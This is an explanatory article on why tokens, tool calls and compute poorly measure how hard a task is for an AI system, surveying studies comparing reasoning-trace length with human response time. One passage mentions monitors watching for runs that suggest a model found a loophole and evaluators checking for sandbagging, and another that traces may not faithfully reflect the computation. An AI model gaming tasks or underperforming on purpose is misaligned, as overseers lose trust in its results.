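# Why tokens, tool calls and compute are an unreliable measure of how hard a task is for an AI system

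## What is spent, what difficulty means, and how one is inferred from the other

AI systems built on language models use measurable resources on every task: tokens (pieces of text), tool calls (calls to outside software), computing power and money. Developers, evaluators and safety researchers often take the amount used as a sign of how hard the task was. People also take longer over harder problems, and on average the inference holds for AI systems too. But resource use also depends on the model's training, the settings its user picks and the software around it, so high resource use alone is weaker evidence of a hard task than it looks.

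### Tokens, tool calls and effort settings

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, often a common word or part of a rarer one. Each new token requires another pass through the model's network, so computation grows with the number of tokens.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. The working consists of reasoning tokens, and its full text for one attempt is called a reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request. OpenAI bills for these tokens and reports their number, but does not show the text. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes a similar arrangement, in which customers get a count of the reasoning tokens and either a summary of the reasoning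 or no reasoning text at all. In the guide's sample record, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are reasoning, so the answer makes up about a tenth of the output.

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command" or "search for this phrase". A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model processes the earlier steps again at each new one, so input tokens accumulate and totals can reach millions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) allowed models between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt in its main experiment. That budget covered input, output and reasoning tokens together, and a separate limit held reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call. Such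 a total measures something different from a count of reasoning tokens alone, so a usage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

Users control token use in two main ways. A token budget is a hard limit. If a model reaches it mid-reasoning, the user may pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer, so OpenAI recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. An effort setting is a softer control. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic's reference page *Effort* describes the equivalent setting for Claude models as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The Claude setting affects every kind of output token, and lowering it also produces fewer and shorter tool calls.

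How much a model reasons depends partly on default settings, model version, wording and conversation length, none of which has anything to do with how hard the task is. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a user who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level gets a lower one. Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as it did on Sonnet 5. Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages reasoning, and the amount of reasoning per request tends to fall as a conversation grows longer.

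### Four senses of difficulty

Around 1960, Carl Pomerance, later a leading researcher on factoring, had five minutes to factor 8051 in a high-school mathematics contest. Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that there was enough time to divide by every candidate divisor up to about 90. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The cleverer method is to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which gives (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

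Whether that is a hard task depends on what "hard" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

One is the length of the shortest solution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define the complexity of a question *x* as

κ(*x*) = min { ℓ(τ) : *v*(*x*, τ) = 1 }

Here τ is a sequence of elementary steps on a fixed computing machine, ℓ(τ) is the number of steps in it, and *v* is a checker that returns 1 if the sequence is a valid solution and 0 otherwise. If no valid solution exists, κ(*x*) is infinite. By this measure 8051 is easy, since the solution fits on one line. The definition counts the steps of the solution but not the search for it, which was the part Pomerance found hard. Its advantage is that it depends only on the question, whoever is solving it. Its drawback is that in general it can't feasibly be computed, because showing that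 a solution is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter sequences, and their number can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that an ideal reasoning model would use compute in proportion to κ(*x*), a pattern that existing models follow only in part.

Human time is the time a skilled person needs. Factoring 8051 takes a few seconds for someone who spots the two squares, but it took the young Pomerance more than five minutes. Someone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt, close to the worst case for a number of this size. Evaluators like human time because it has a familiar unit, but measuring it is expensive, so some let a model estimate it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use the coding agent Codex, checked such estimates on 1,000 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The estimates correlated at 0.65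 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This is enough to sort simple problems from complicated ones, but it leaves more than half of the variation in human time unexplained.

A third sense of difficulty is a model's failure rate, 1 − *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of correct answers in *n* attempts at the same task. The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator combines those attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, uses six attempts per question and reports two further measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts drawn from the six is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* are. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a correct one, but pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of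 the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failure.

Failure rates also depend on which models took the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by using the whole pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. The resulting difficulty scale has no natural unit, so *BRIDGE* (2026) anchors it to human completion time.

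The last sense is the minimum sufficient budget, which is the least reasoning a given model needs to reach the correct answer. Lee, Che and Peng (2025) proposed an early version, called "token complexity", in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*. They put each question to a model with 31 different instructions about length and style, such as "be concise", and looked for a threshold length above which the answers were right. On one sample question for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold was about 53 tokens. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, a rule with one threshold per question matched between 90% and 97% of the outcomes. Each threshold was fitted to the same answers it was tested on, which inflates that figure. The models also date from 2024 and did not produce the long reasoning traces of later ones.

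In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reasoning models by making them answer from partial traces. They prefer the minimum sufficient budget to average trace length or pass@k because those measures also depend on how the evaluator samples answers and how wordy the model is. The drawback is that difficulty then depends on the model as well as the task. A model that has memorised the factors of 8051 needs no reasoning tokens, while one that has to test 23 primes, at an illustrative 20 tokens each, needs 460. A model that never reaches the right answer has no minimum sufficient budget to measure.

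Real benchmarks also contain tasks that are difficult in one of these senses but not in another. On the questions in Humanity's First Exam that all four human solvers got right, the median human time was one minute. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly. But when Kelly and colleagues required all sixteen answers to be correct, from four attempts at each of four closely related questions, the same models succeeded on only 85.8% of these groups of questions on average. The benchmark's designers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the result shows that short human time and unreliable performance can occur together, but not how often they do.

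*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, gives a better idea of how often difficulty for humans and difficulty for agents differ, because it sorts a whole benchmark by both. Tasks that take a person under 30 minutes count as easy for humans. Only 11.1% of these were also easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged a score above 0.7, while 44.4% were hard, with an average below 0.3. The two measures agreed better on tasks that take a person over two hours, 76.3% of which were also hard for agents. The number of steps agents took rose with human time. Agents stayed in the lowest band, up to 150 steps, on 20.8% of the tasks that were shortest for humans and on none of the longest. Spending can therefore rise with difficulty for humans on a benchmark where many tasks that are easy for humans are hard for agents, so anyone claiming that spending tracks difficulty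 needs to specify which kind of difficulty they mean.

### A simple model of spending

Designers of tests for people met the same problem with response times. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) compares two test items at points where students have the same chance of full credit. The estimated time scale is 21 seconds for one item and 100 seconds for the other, so two items of matched difficulty can differ greatly in the time they take. For another item, the same analysis predicts identical response times for a student with a 20% chance of full credit and a student with an 80% chance, provided both work at the same speed, so response time would not help tell them apart.

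Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, carry this approach over to language models. They write the number of reasoning tokens *T* that model *i* produces on question *j* as

log *T*ᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + noise

where ωⱼ is the question's demand for reasoning, τᵢ is the model's "speed" (a fast model reasons briefly), and φⱼ sets how strongly speed matters on that question. Whether the answer is right has an equation of its own, with a separate difficulty term. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, which suits token counts, because a wordy model tends to produce some multiple of what a terse one does and not a fixed number of extra tokens.

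The fits to 138 model set-ups on four mathematics benchmarks show why the speed term is needed. On the same 30 questions from a 2025 competition, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-32B each solved 14, but the first averaged 5,922 reasoning tokens and the second 8,333, about 40% more. Xu and colleagues capped reasoning at 10,240 tokens, so the gap might well have been wider without the cap.

The same form has room for more causes. A fuller version is

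log(spending) = *D* + *M* + *F* + *B* + *H* + *I* + ε

with the terms in the table below. If the logarithm is to base 10, adding 0.3 to any one term roughly doubles spending.

| Term | What it covers | What an observer usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, difficulty | The demands of the task, in one of the four senses | Nothing directly; this is the unknown |
| *M*, trained habits | How long the model tends to reason whatever the task | Only an average, after many runs on tasks of known difficulty |
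| *F*, familiarity | How closely the task resembles the training data | Very little, unless the developer opens the data to inspection |
| *B*, budget and effort | Token limits, effort setting, wording of the prompt | Everything, for whoever sends the request; otherwise what that person reports |
| *H*, harness | Tools, memory, limits on steps | The same as for budget and effort |
| *I*, incentives | Anything besides solving the task that rewards more or less spending, in training or in the test | Hardly anything |
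| ε, chance | Random variation between runs | The spread, if the observer repeats the run |

A confound is a cause other than difficulty that changes spending, so an observer who has only the amount spent cannot separate its effect from that of difficulty. One measured amount gives one equation with seven unknowns. If the same model attempts two tasks with the same settings and harness, *M*, *B* and *H* cancel out of the difference between the two logarithms, and repeated runs reduce the contribution of chance. Repetition does not remove the effects of familiarity and incentives, because they can differ from task to task just as difficulty does.

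The model is a simplification, mainly because real causes interact. According to Anthropic, at low effort Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks but still reasons on tasks that are hard enough, so the effect of the setting depends on the difficulty. Habits can also vary by subject, and then they do not cancel when a geometry problem is compared with a coding problem.

### How much a long run proves

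An example with invented numbers shows how one unseen cause affects the inference. Suppose tasks are equally likely to be easy or hard, and the base-10 logarithm of the token count follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3.3 for easy tasks, a mean of 3.8 for hard ones, and a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. A typical easy run then takes about 2,000 tokens and a typical hard run about 6,300.

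An observer sees a run of 10,000 tokens, whose logarithm is 4.0. That is 1.75 standard deviations above the easy mean and 0.5 above the hard mean. The height of a normal curve at *z* standard deviations from its mean is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), which comes to 0.216 for easy and 0.882 for hard. By Bayes' rule the probability that the task was hard is

0.882 / (0.882 + 0.216) ≈ 0.80

Now suppose that 30% of easy runs are overlong for some reason unrelated to difficulty, such as a trained habit of checking the answer again and again. The logarithms of these runs have mean 4.0 and the same standard deviation. The height for easy tasks becomes 0.7 × 0.216 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.451, and the probability falls to

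0.882 / (0.882 + 0.451) ≈ 0.66

The odds in favour of "hard" have dropped from about 4:1 to about 2:1, although the observer has seen the same run. An observer who did not know about the overlong runs would still put the probability at 80%. If only one task in ten is hard, the probability is about 31% when the overlong runs are ignored and about 18% when they are taken into account.

Short runs are similarly uncertain evidence that a task is easy. With the original numbers, a task that takes 1,000 tokens is about 85% likely to be easy. If 30% of runs on hard tasks stop early instead, with mean 3.0, that probability also falls to about 66%.

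Three practical uses depend on this inference. People who monitor models as they work look for resource use that does not fit the task, such as a very short run on a hard problem, which may mean that the model found a loophole instead of a solution. Evaluators who worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a capability test, want to know whether a model that failed did as much work as the task required. Forecasters use token budgets and costs to judge which tasks future systems will manage, and they go wrong if they conclude that a task is beyond a model's ability when the model only ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out this risk in evaluations with tight limits.

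## Evidence that models reason longer on harder questions

The best evidence that token counts reflect difficulty comes from comparing models with people. Psychologists commonly treat response time as a sign of how demanding a question is. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found that questions that take people longer also draw longer reasoning traces from models, on average. PNAS published the paper in November 2025 and three objections to it over the following months.

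### Trace length and human response time

De Varda and colleagues mainly used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone can download. They gave people and models seven kinds of problem: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (inferring an order from statements such as "A is taller than B"), intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, and ARC. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the work a problem requires, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

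*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a comparison of how long people took to answer questions with how many tokens models used to reason through them. Within tasks, questions that took people longer tended to get longer reasoning traces, with an average correlation of 0.57 over the seven tasks. When times and token counts were averaged for each task, the correlation between the averages was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

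These correlations are easier to interpret as betting odds. Suppose the logarithms of trace length and response time follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. For two questions picked at random, the one with the longer trace is also the one that takes people longer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With a correlation of 0.57, the syllogism with the longer trace is the one people find harder 69% of the time, so trace length helps in guessing which of two is harder, but the guess is still wrong about three times in ten. With a correlation of 0.97, the figure is 92%. That higher correlation comes from only seven points, each an average over many questions and people, so most of the chance variation has cancelled out.

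The match is more impressive because nobody trained the models to produce it. It emerged as developers rewarded the models for correct answers. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that developers don't care whether their models solve problems as people do.

### The objections in PNAS

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model solve the task. They varied the length of the traces that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced on six of the tasks, by changing its effort setting or removing the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add one-digit numbers, although people take longer to add two-digit numbers.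 Models can write lengthy traces even for "2 + 2". Vankov and colleagues suspect that training data pairs harder problems with longer worked examples, and that models may just reproduce this pattern.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and does rise with the complexity of a sum, though it starts very low for trivial sums. Accuracy is also a problematic test because more reasoning can't improve it on questions the model already gets right. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found that, on a different task, higher effort improved accuracy on the hardest third of the questions.

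Still, the experiment by Vankov and colleagues matters for anyone who infers difficulty from how much a model reasons. If the model answers most questions in a task correctly without a trace, it needs almost no reasoning tokens for them. When it writes traces anyway, they can still be longer for the questions that people find harder. Trace length then carries information about difficulty for humans, but it greatly overstates how much reasoning the model needed.

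Yueqing Hu, first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, had earlier raised a different objection in a letter to PNAS, arguing that reasoning text may be "performative scaffolding", which influences the text that follows without faithfully recording the computation behind the answer. Independent work at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), supports this concern. In that work, 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

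De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of a trace can match the effort of human thinking even if the trace is not faithful. De Varda had already told MIT News that the traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. The reply seems correct, since a person may mutter for longer on hard problems even if the words are a poor guide to the thinking. But it also means that a token count is an indirect sign of difficulty, and that some of the counted tokens may contribute nothing to the answer.

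Marin Dujmović raised the last objection, comparing a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a common mechanism. They described the match as holding at the "rational" level, meaning that two systems may distribute limited effort similarly because they face the same problems, whatever happens inside them. This settles a good part of the dispute for psychologists, but without a known mechanism, people who monitor models have little basis for predicting when the match will fail.

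### What happens when the effort setting changes

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much effort a user requests. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC because it may depend more on visual and spatial skills than on verbal reasoning. They also had the models always pick the most probable token, which removes most of the random variation between runs.

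Within tasks, trace length correlated with human response time at all three settings, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. The average within-task correlation was roughly 0.51 at each setting, and the correlation across tasks stayed at about 0.89.

The effort settings hardly changed the length of the reasoning, so the stable correlation with human times across settings is weak evidence that the result is robust. On arithmetic, the average token count was about the same at high effort as at low effort. The differences on the other tasks were larger, but still small next to the differences between tasks. If a model writes nearly the same traces at two settings, their lengths will correlate with human times to nearly the same degree, whatever the reason for the correlation. Hu and Wang acknowledge that the stability would be uninformative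 if the settings failed to change reasoning effort. They interpret the small effect as evidence that the setting acts as an upper limit on reasoning, while training determines how the model distributes tokens among questions.

The statistics don't resolve the question either. Hu and Wang computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The values of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the data are about 2.4 times as probable if effort makes no difference to the match as if it does. By convention, a ratio below three is inconclusive, and each comparison used only twelve pairs of values.

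The effort setting can have a much stronger effect in other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how the presentation of options affects models' choices, estimates that GPT-5's reasoning in one condition cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Presentation also affected the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about three times as high when one option was marked as the default, with the effort setting unchanged.

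Hu and Wang's arithmetic comparisons are better evidence against the claim that models write long traces indiscriminately. They split the problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, sums without a carry against sums with one, two numbers against three, and one-digit against two-digit numbers. Each comparison covered problems in numerals and in words, for both models, which gives 16 predictions at each of three effort settings. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of the 48 cases. This count somewhat overstates the evidence, because token counts on arithmetic barely changed with effort, so the three sets of 16 nearly repeat one another.

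The carry comparison is probably the most informative because it uses problems of equal length. For example, 27 + 45 needs a carry and 23 + 45 does not. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the problems were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning traces. GPT-OSS-20B did not show a reliable carry effect in numerals, and the effect was not significant by the usual standard when the two models were pooled. The length of the larger model's traces therefore seems to depend on the structure of a sum, but the evidence is one contrast in one family of models.

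### The effect of distillation

Training affects the match between trace length and human response time much more than the effort setting did. Hu had worked with other colleagues on distillation, in which a "student" reasoning model learns to imitate the written traces of a stronger "teacher". The teachers had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for correct answers. Their trace lengths correlated with human response times at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.34 for the students, although the students still wrote long traces in the same style. In the earlier bet on two questions, the chance of picking the one that people find harder drops from about 72% to 61%.

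The drop bears on Vankov and colleagues' explanation that models match human times because they have imitated longer examples for harder problems. If imitation were the only cause, students trained on exactly such examples should match human times well. They match them less well than their teachers do, which suggests that reinforcement learning adds something beyond imitation. This doesn't show that the teachers adjust their reasoning to each problem as they go, because they might have learned a general rule about which kinds of question to answer with more text.

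Two models can produce similar-looking traces of thousands of tokens, yet trace length can be a much better indicator of difficulty for one than for the other. Users often can't tell which, because they don't know how the developers trained each model or how much of that training was imitation.

### Why question length matters

Longer questions take people longer to read, and they may also lead a model to write more, for instance because it restates the facts before working on them. Question length can therefore explain some or all of a correlation between human time and token count.

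The problem can be large. In Arthur's experiment, the length of an item correlated with response time at 0.67. The experiment tested abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence), and 120 people each answered 40 items from a pool of 160. Each item gave two observations and two possible explanations. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The possible explanations were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or, correctly, that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

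The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that question length predicts and correlates what remains. Writing *t* for tokens, *h* for human time and *q* for question length, all on a logarithmic scale, the formula is

*r*(*t*,*h* | *q*) = [*r*(*t*,*h*) − *r*(*t*,*q*) · *r*(*h*,*q*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*t*,*q*)²)(1 − *r*(*h*,*q*)²)]

Suppose, for illustration, that tokens correlate with question length at 0.6. Since question length correlates with human time at 0.67, tokens and human time would correlate at about 0.40 even if length were the only link between them. Controlling for question length would reduce an observed correlation of 0.60 between tokens and human time to a partial correlation of about 0.33.

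After this adjustment, trace length still correlated with human time for all seven reasoning models that Arthur tested, with correlations ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. Its correlation was not statistically distinguishable from DeepSeek-R1's.

Adjusting for question length with a partial correlation can also remove some of the difficulty being measured. A question with more facts may be harder because there is more to weigh, and the adjustment discards that difficulty along with the reading time. The comparison of arithmetic problems with and without carrying needs no such adjustment because the problems are the same length. Experiments that control the material from the start also avoid the need for it.

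### Where the match holds and where it fails

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes an experiment in content moderation. In it, 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one more likely broke a hate speech policy. Davidson set the difficulty in advance. A pair is easy to judge when only one post contains a racist slur. When both contain the same slur, the judge has to consider other details, such as the topic and the replies. The inputs were similar in length, and no answer was officially correct, so the models could not simply have learned to write more where an answer is harder to verify.

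People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur. The models' traces were longer too, by 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 306% for Qwen 3.5 9B. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, because the change in the posts caused both increases. The size of the increase also differs greatly between models, so a trace 50% longer than usual was typical for Gemini on the harder pairs but would have been short for Qwen.

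For single decisions, the correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged all decisions for each combination of slurs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. There were about 27,000 decisions and 28 combinations, so each average covered nearly a thousand decisions on average, and differences between individual people, posts and traces largely cancelled out. If we compare two single decisions, the one with the longer trace also took the human longer about 55% of the time. If we compare two of the averages, this happens more than 80% of the time.

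Much of that noise comes from the people, some of whom rush through online surveys, but the models' reasoning traces are noisy too. Arthur ran three models many times on each question, with the usual randomness in their choice of tokens, and averaged the token counts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the partial correlation rose from 0.41 for a single run without randomness to 0.55, and the correlation took 19 runs to stabilize. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose only slightly, and the difference could have been chance.

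Reasoning tokens do not always match human response times. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked people and models about invented Italian-looking words such as "mavinchi". In one experiment, participants chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real word. In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer in meaning to an invented one. The researchers counted reasoning tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini under two prompts in each experiment, which gave eight correlations with human response time. Only one, 0.28 for o4-mini, was significant at the usual 5% level. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if no relation existed.

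Each experiment had only 50 items, too few to detect a weak relation reliably, so the study can't rule one out. It is also plausible that there is no relation, because models may not use the cues that make an item easy or hard for people. In that case there is little reason to expect their token counts to follow people's response times. People seem to judge invented words by familiar fragments of spelling, but a model receives the word already cut into tokens, which may split those fragments. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, divides "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". In the experiment with two invented words, the reasoning models agreed with people no more often than chance.

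Some kinds of difficulty may not affect trace length, even when a model can do the task. Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, used problems that amount to tracking a simple machine as it moves from one state to another. The trace length at which a model was most likely to be right increased with the number of moves but did not depend on the number of states the machine had. For example, a light switch flipped 100 times has two states and makes 100 moves, while a machine with many more states might make only five moves. Token counts seem better suited to measuring difficulty that comes from more moves, which resembles the length of a solution, than difficulty that comes from more states.

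### Harder questions and longer attempts at the same question

These correlations all compare different questions, so they don't show what it means when one attempt at a question runs longer than other attempts at the same question. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026; Han-yu Wang of the University of Hong Kong, not Hu's co-author) distinguishes "difficulty registration", the tendency to spend more on harder questions, from "deliberation allocation", how a person or model distributes further work once a question has proved difficult. Two solvers can spend more on nearly the same questions and still differ in when they give up.

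Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, and reported the fullest results for the ARC puzzles. Models tended to produce longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were weak, at 0.16 to 0.30. Failed traces were also about 2.2 times as long as successful ones when Wang pooled the models. Most of that gap could arise because hard puzzles produce both long traces and failures. Wang therefore gave each puzzle its own baseline in the statistical model, so that it compared only attempts at the same puzzle.

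A smaller gap remained on the same puzzle, where failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. For people, successful attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The failed model traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", even after Wang adjusted for their length.

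The pattern varies by task. On intuitive reasoning, failed traces were again longer than successful ones on the same question, by about 39%. On relational reasoning, successful traces were about 36% longer when Wang analysed the models alone. The difference reversed direction when Wang analysed models and people together on the questions they shared, because the much larger human sample then largely determined each question's baseline. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

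Each model attempted each question only once, so these figures can only compare different models on a given puzzle, such as a DeepSeek-R1 trace that succeeded and a GLM-4.5-Air trace that failed. They don't establish that if DeepSeek-R1 attempted the same puzzle 50 times, its longer runs would fail more often.

The human data are the clearest example of why a correlation across questions can't be used to judge a single attempt. People spend longer on average on the puzzles they fail more often, but on any given puzzle, the longer attempts succeed more often. Someone who knew only the first fact would expect a slow attempt to fail, even though it is more likely to succeed than a quick attempt at the same puzzle.

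The same caution applies to one long trace from a model. Repeated runs on the question would show whether the length was a fluke, but not whether the extra reasoning helps. For that, Wang proposes an experiment that assigns runs of the same model on the same question to different token budgets at random, and then estimates

*p*(correct | do(*B* = *b*), model, question)

where "do" indicates that the experimenter sets the budget *B* instead of merely observing how much the model used. If accuracy rises with the budget, longer reasoning is useful on average, even though some long runs still fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the additional tokens contribute little, however hard the question may be for people.

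## How unfamiliar, combined and very hard problems break the link

The comparisons with people mostly used familiar kinds of question, such as arithmetic and syllogisms. The link between token count and difficulty can fail when a problem differs from the training data, combines several questions, or is far beyond the model's ability. This can happen even if nothing in training or testing rewards longer or shorter reasoning.

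### Unfamiliar problems

Outsiders can't easily measure how familiar a problem is to a commercial model, because they don't have its training data. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Performative Thinking?* by training a small model from scratch on a single task, finding a path through a maze.

Each maze is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, and each cell is either free or a wall. The model learned to write out a search before giving the path. Its examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to examine and always picks one with the lowest value of

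*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

*g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to cell *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the steps remaining, ignoring the walls. The trace has one entry for each cell A* adds to its list and one for each cell it examines. Palod and colleagues defined difficulty as the number of these operations, so they knew exactly how long the trace for each maze should be.

The training set contained 500,000 mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes with only one route between any two free cells. The model found a correct path in 80% of 1,000 new Wilson mazes, and the length of its traces visibly followed that of the A* traces.

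Palod and colleagues then removed the walls. A person can see a path across an empty grid at once, but the model produced a valid path on only 5 of 100 grids. Its trace lengths bore little relation to those of A*, and on some of the easiest grids it reached the 32,000-token limit without giving an answer. A trace that adds and examines every cell in the grid once would have only 1,800 entries of five symbols each, or about 9,000 tokens if each symbol is one token.

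An empty grid is unlike anything in the training set because it offers so many equally good routes. If the goal is ten cells to the right and ten cells down, there are 184,756 shortest paths. Such a grid can also be hard for A*, because every cell in the rectangle between start and goal has the same value of *f*, and A* may examine all of them depending on how it breaks ties. But the comparison used the actual A* trace for each grid, so this extra work doesn't explain the mismatch.

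The model also attempted 1,000 mazes from each of four other generators. On one unfamiliar type, the relation between trace length and difficulty disappeared. This evidence supports the claim that the link breaks down far from the training data. It doesn't establish the stronger conclusion Palod and colleagues draw, that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data and not on how much computation it requires. They give scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and they don't show that traces get steadily longer as mazes become less familiar, so a long trace isn't a dependable sign of unfamiliarity either.

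The effect is probably weaker in large pretrained models, because the maze model had seen only one kind of maze and learned purely by imitation. Learning by imitation also weakened the match with human response times in the distillation comparison. The pretrained models that Hu and Wang tested wrote more for harder sums, but arithmetic is extremely common in training data, so this is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems.

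Familiarity seems to affect which problems large models can solve. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reports that people scored higher on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, while models scored lower. One explanation is that more of the 2024 questions were in the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The study suggests that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. These results show that the length of the shortest solution can be a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a particular model. They measure accuracy, so they don't show that unfamiliar problems distort token counts in large models as they did in the maze model.

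### Combined problems

If tokens measured difficulty as a ruler measures length, two unrelated questions asked together would take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea. Their "compute law" holds that an ideal reasoning model would satisfy

*C*(*x*) = α κ(*x*) + *o*(κ(*x*))

where *C*(*x*) is the average number of reasoning tokens the model uses on question *x*, κ(*x*) is the number of steps in the shortest solution, and α is a constant for that model. The last term covers overheads, such as introductory phrases, that become negligible as questions get longer.

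Nobody can compute κ for ordinary questions, so Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of the law. The first, monotonicity, says that a more complex question never takes fewer tokens:

κ(*x*₁) ≤ κ(*x*₂) implies *C*(*x*₁) ≤ *C*(*x*₂)

The second is additivity, which they call compositionality. For independent questions, with ⊕ meaning "asked together",

*C*(*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ≈ *C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)

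Together, the two properties imply the law, provided there are plenty of independent questions at every level of complexity. Suppose a two-step question takes *f*(2) tokens and a three-step question takes *f*(3). Combining three two-step questions makes a six-step question that takes 3*f*(2) tokens, and combining two three-step questions makes one that takes 2*f*(3). By monotonicity, equally complex questions take the same number of tokens, so 3*f*(2) = 2*f*(3). Dividing by six gives *f*(2)/2 = *f*(3)/3, so the model uses the same number of tokens per step on both questions.

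To test whether models use more reasoning tokens when a problem takes more steps, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 seed questions in mathematics, science, language and code, and made 30 variants of each. The first variant applies a procedure once, the second applies it twice, and so on up to 30. One question repeatedly updates a small matrix, for example, and another moves through a grid of letters that shifts after every step. They ran 11 models eight times on each variant. For ten of the models, the rank correlation between the number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens was between 0.967 and 0.995, where 1 means both increase in exactly the same order. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.875 overall, 0.151 on code and −0.346 on language. It left its reasoning section empty on some code questions.

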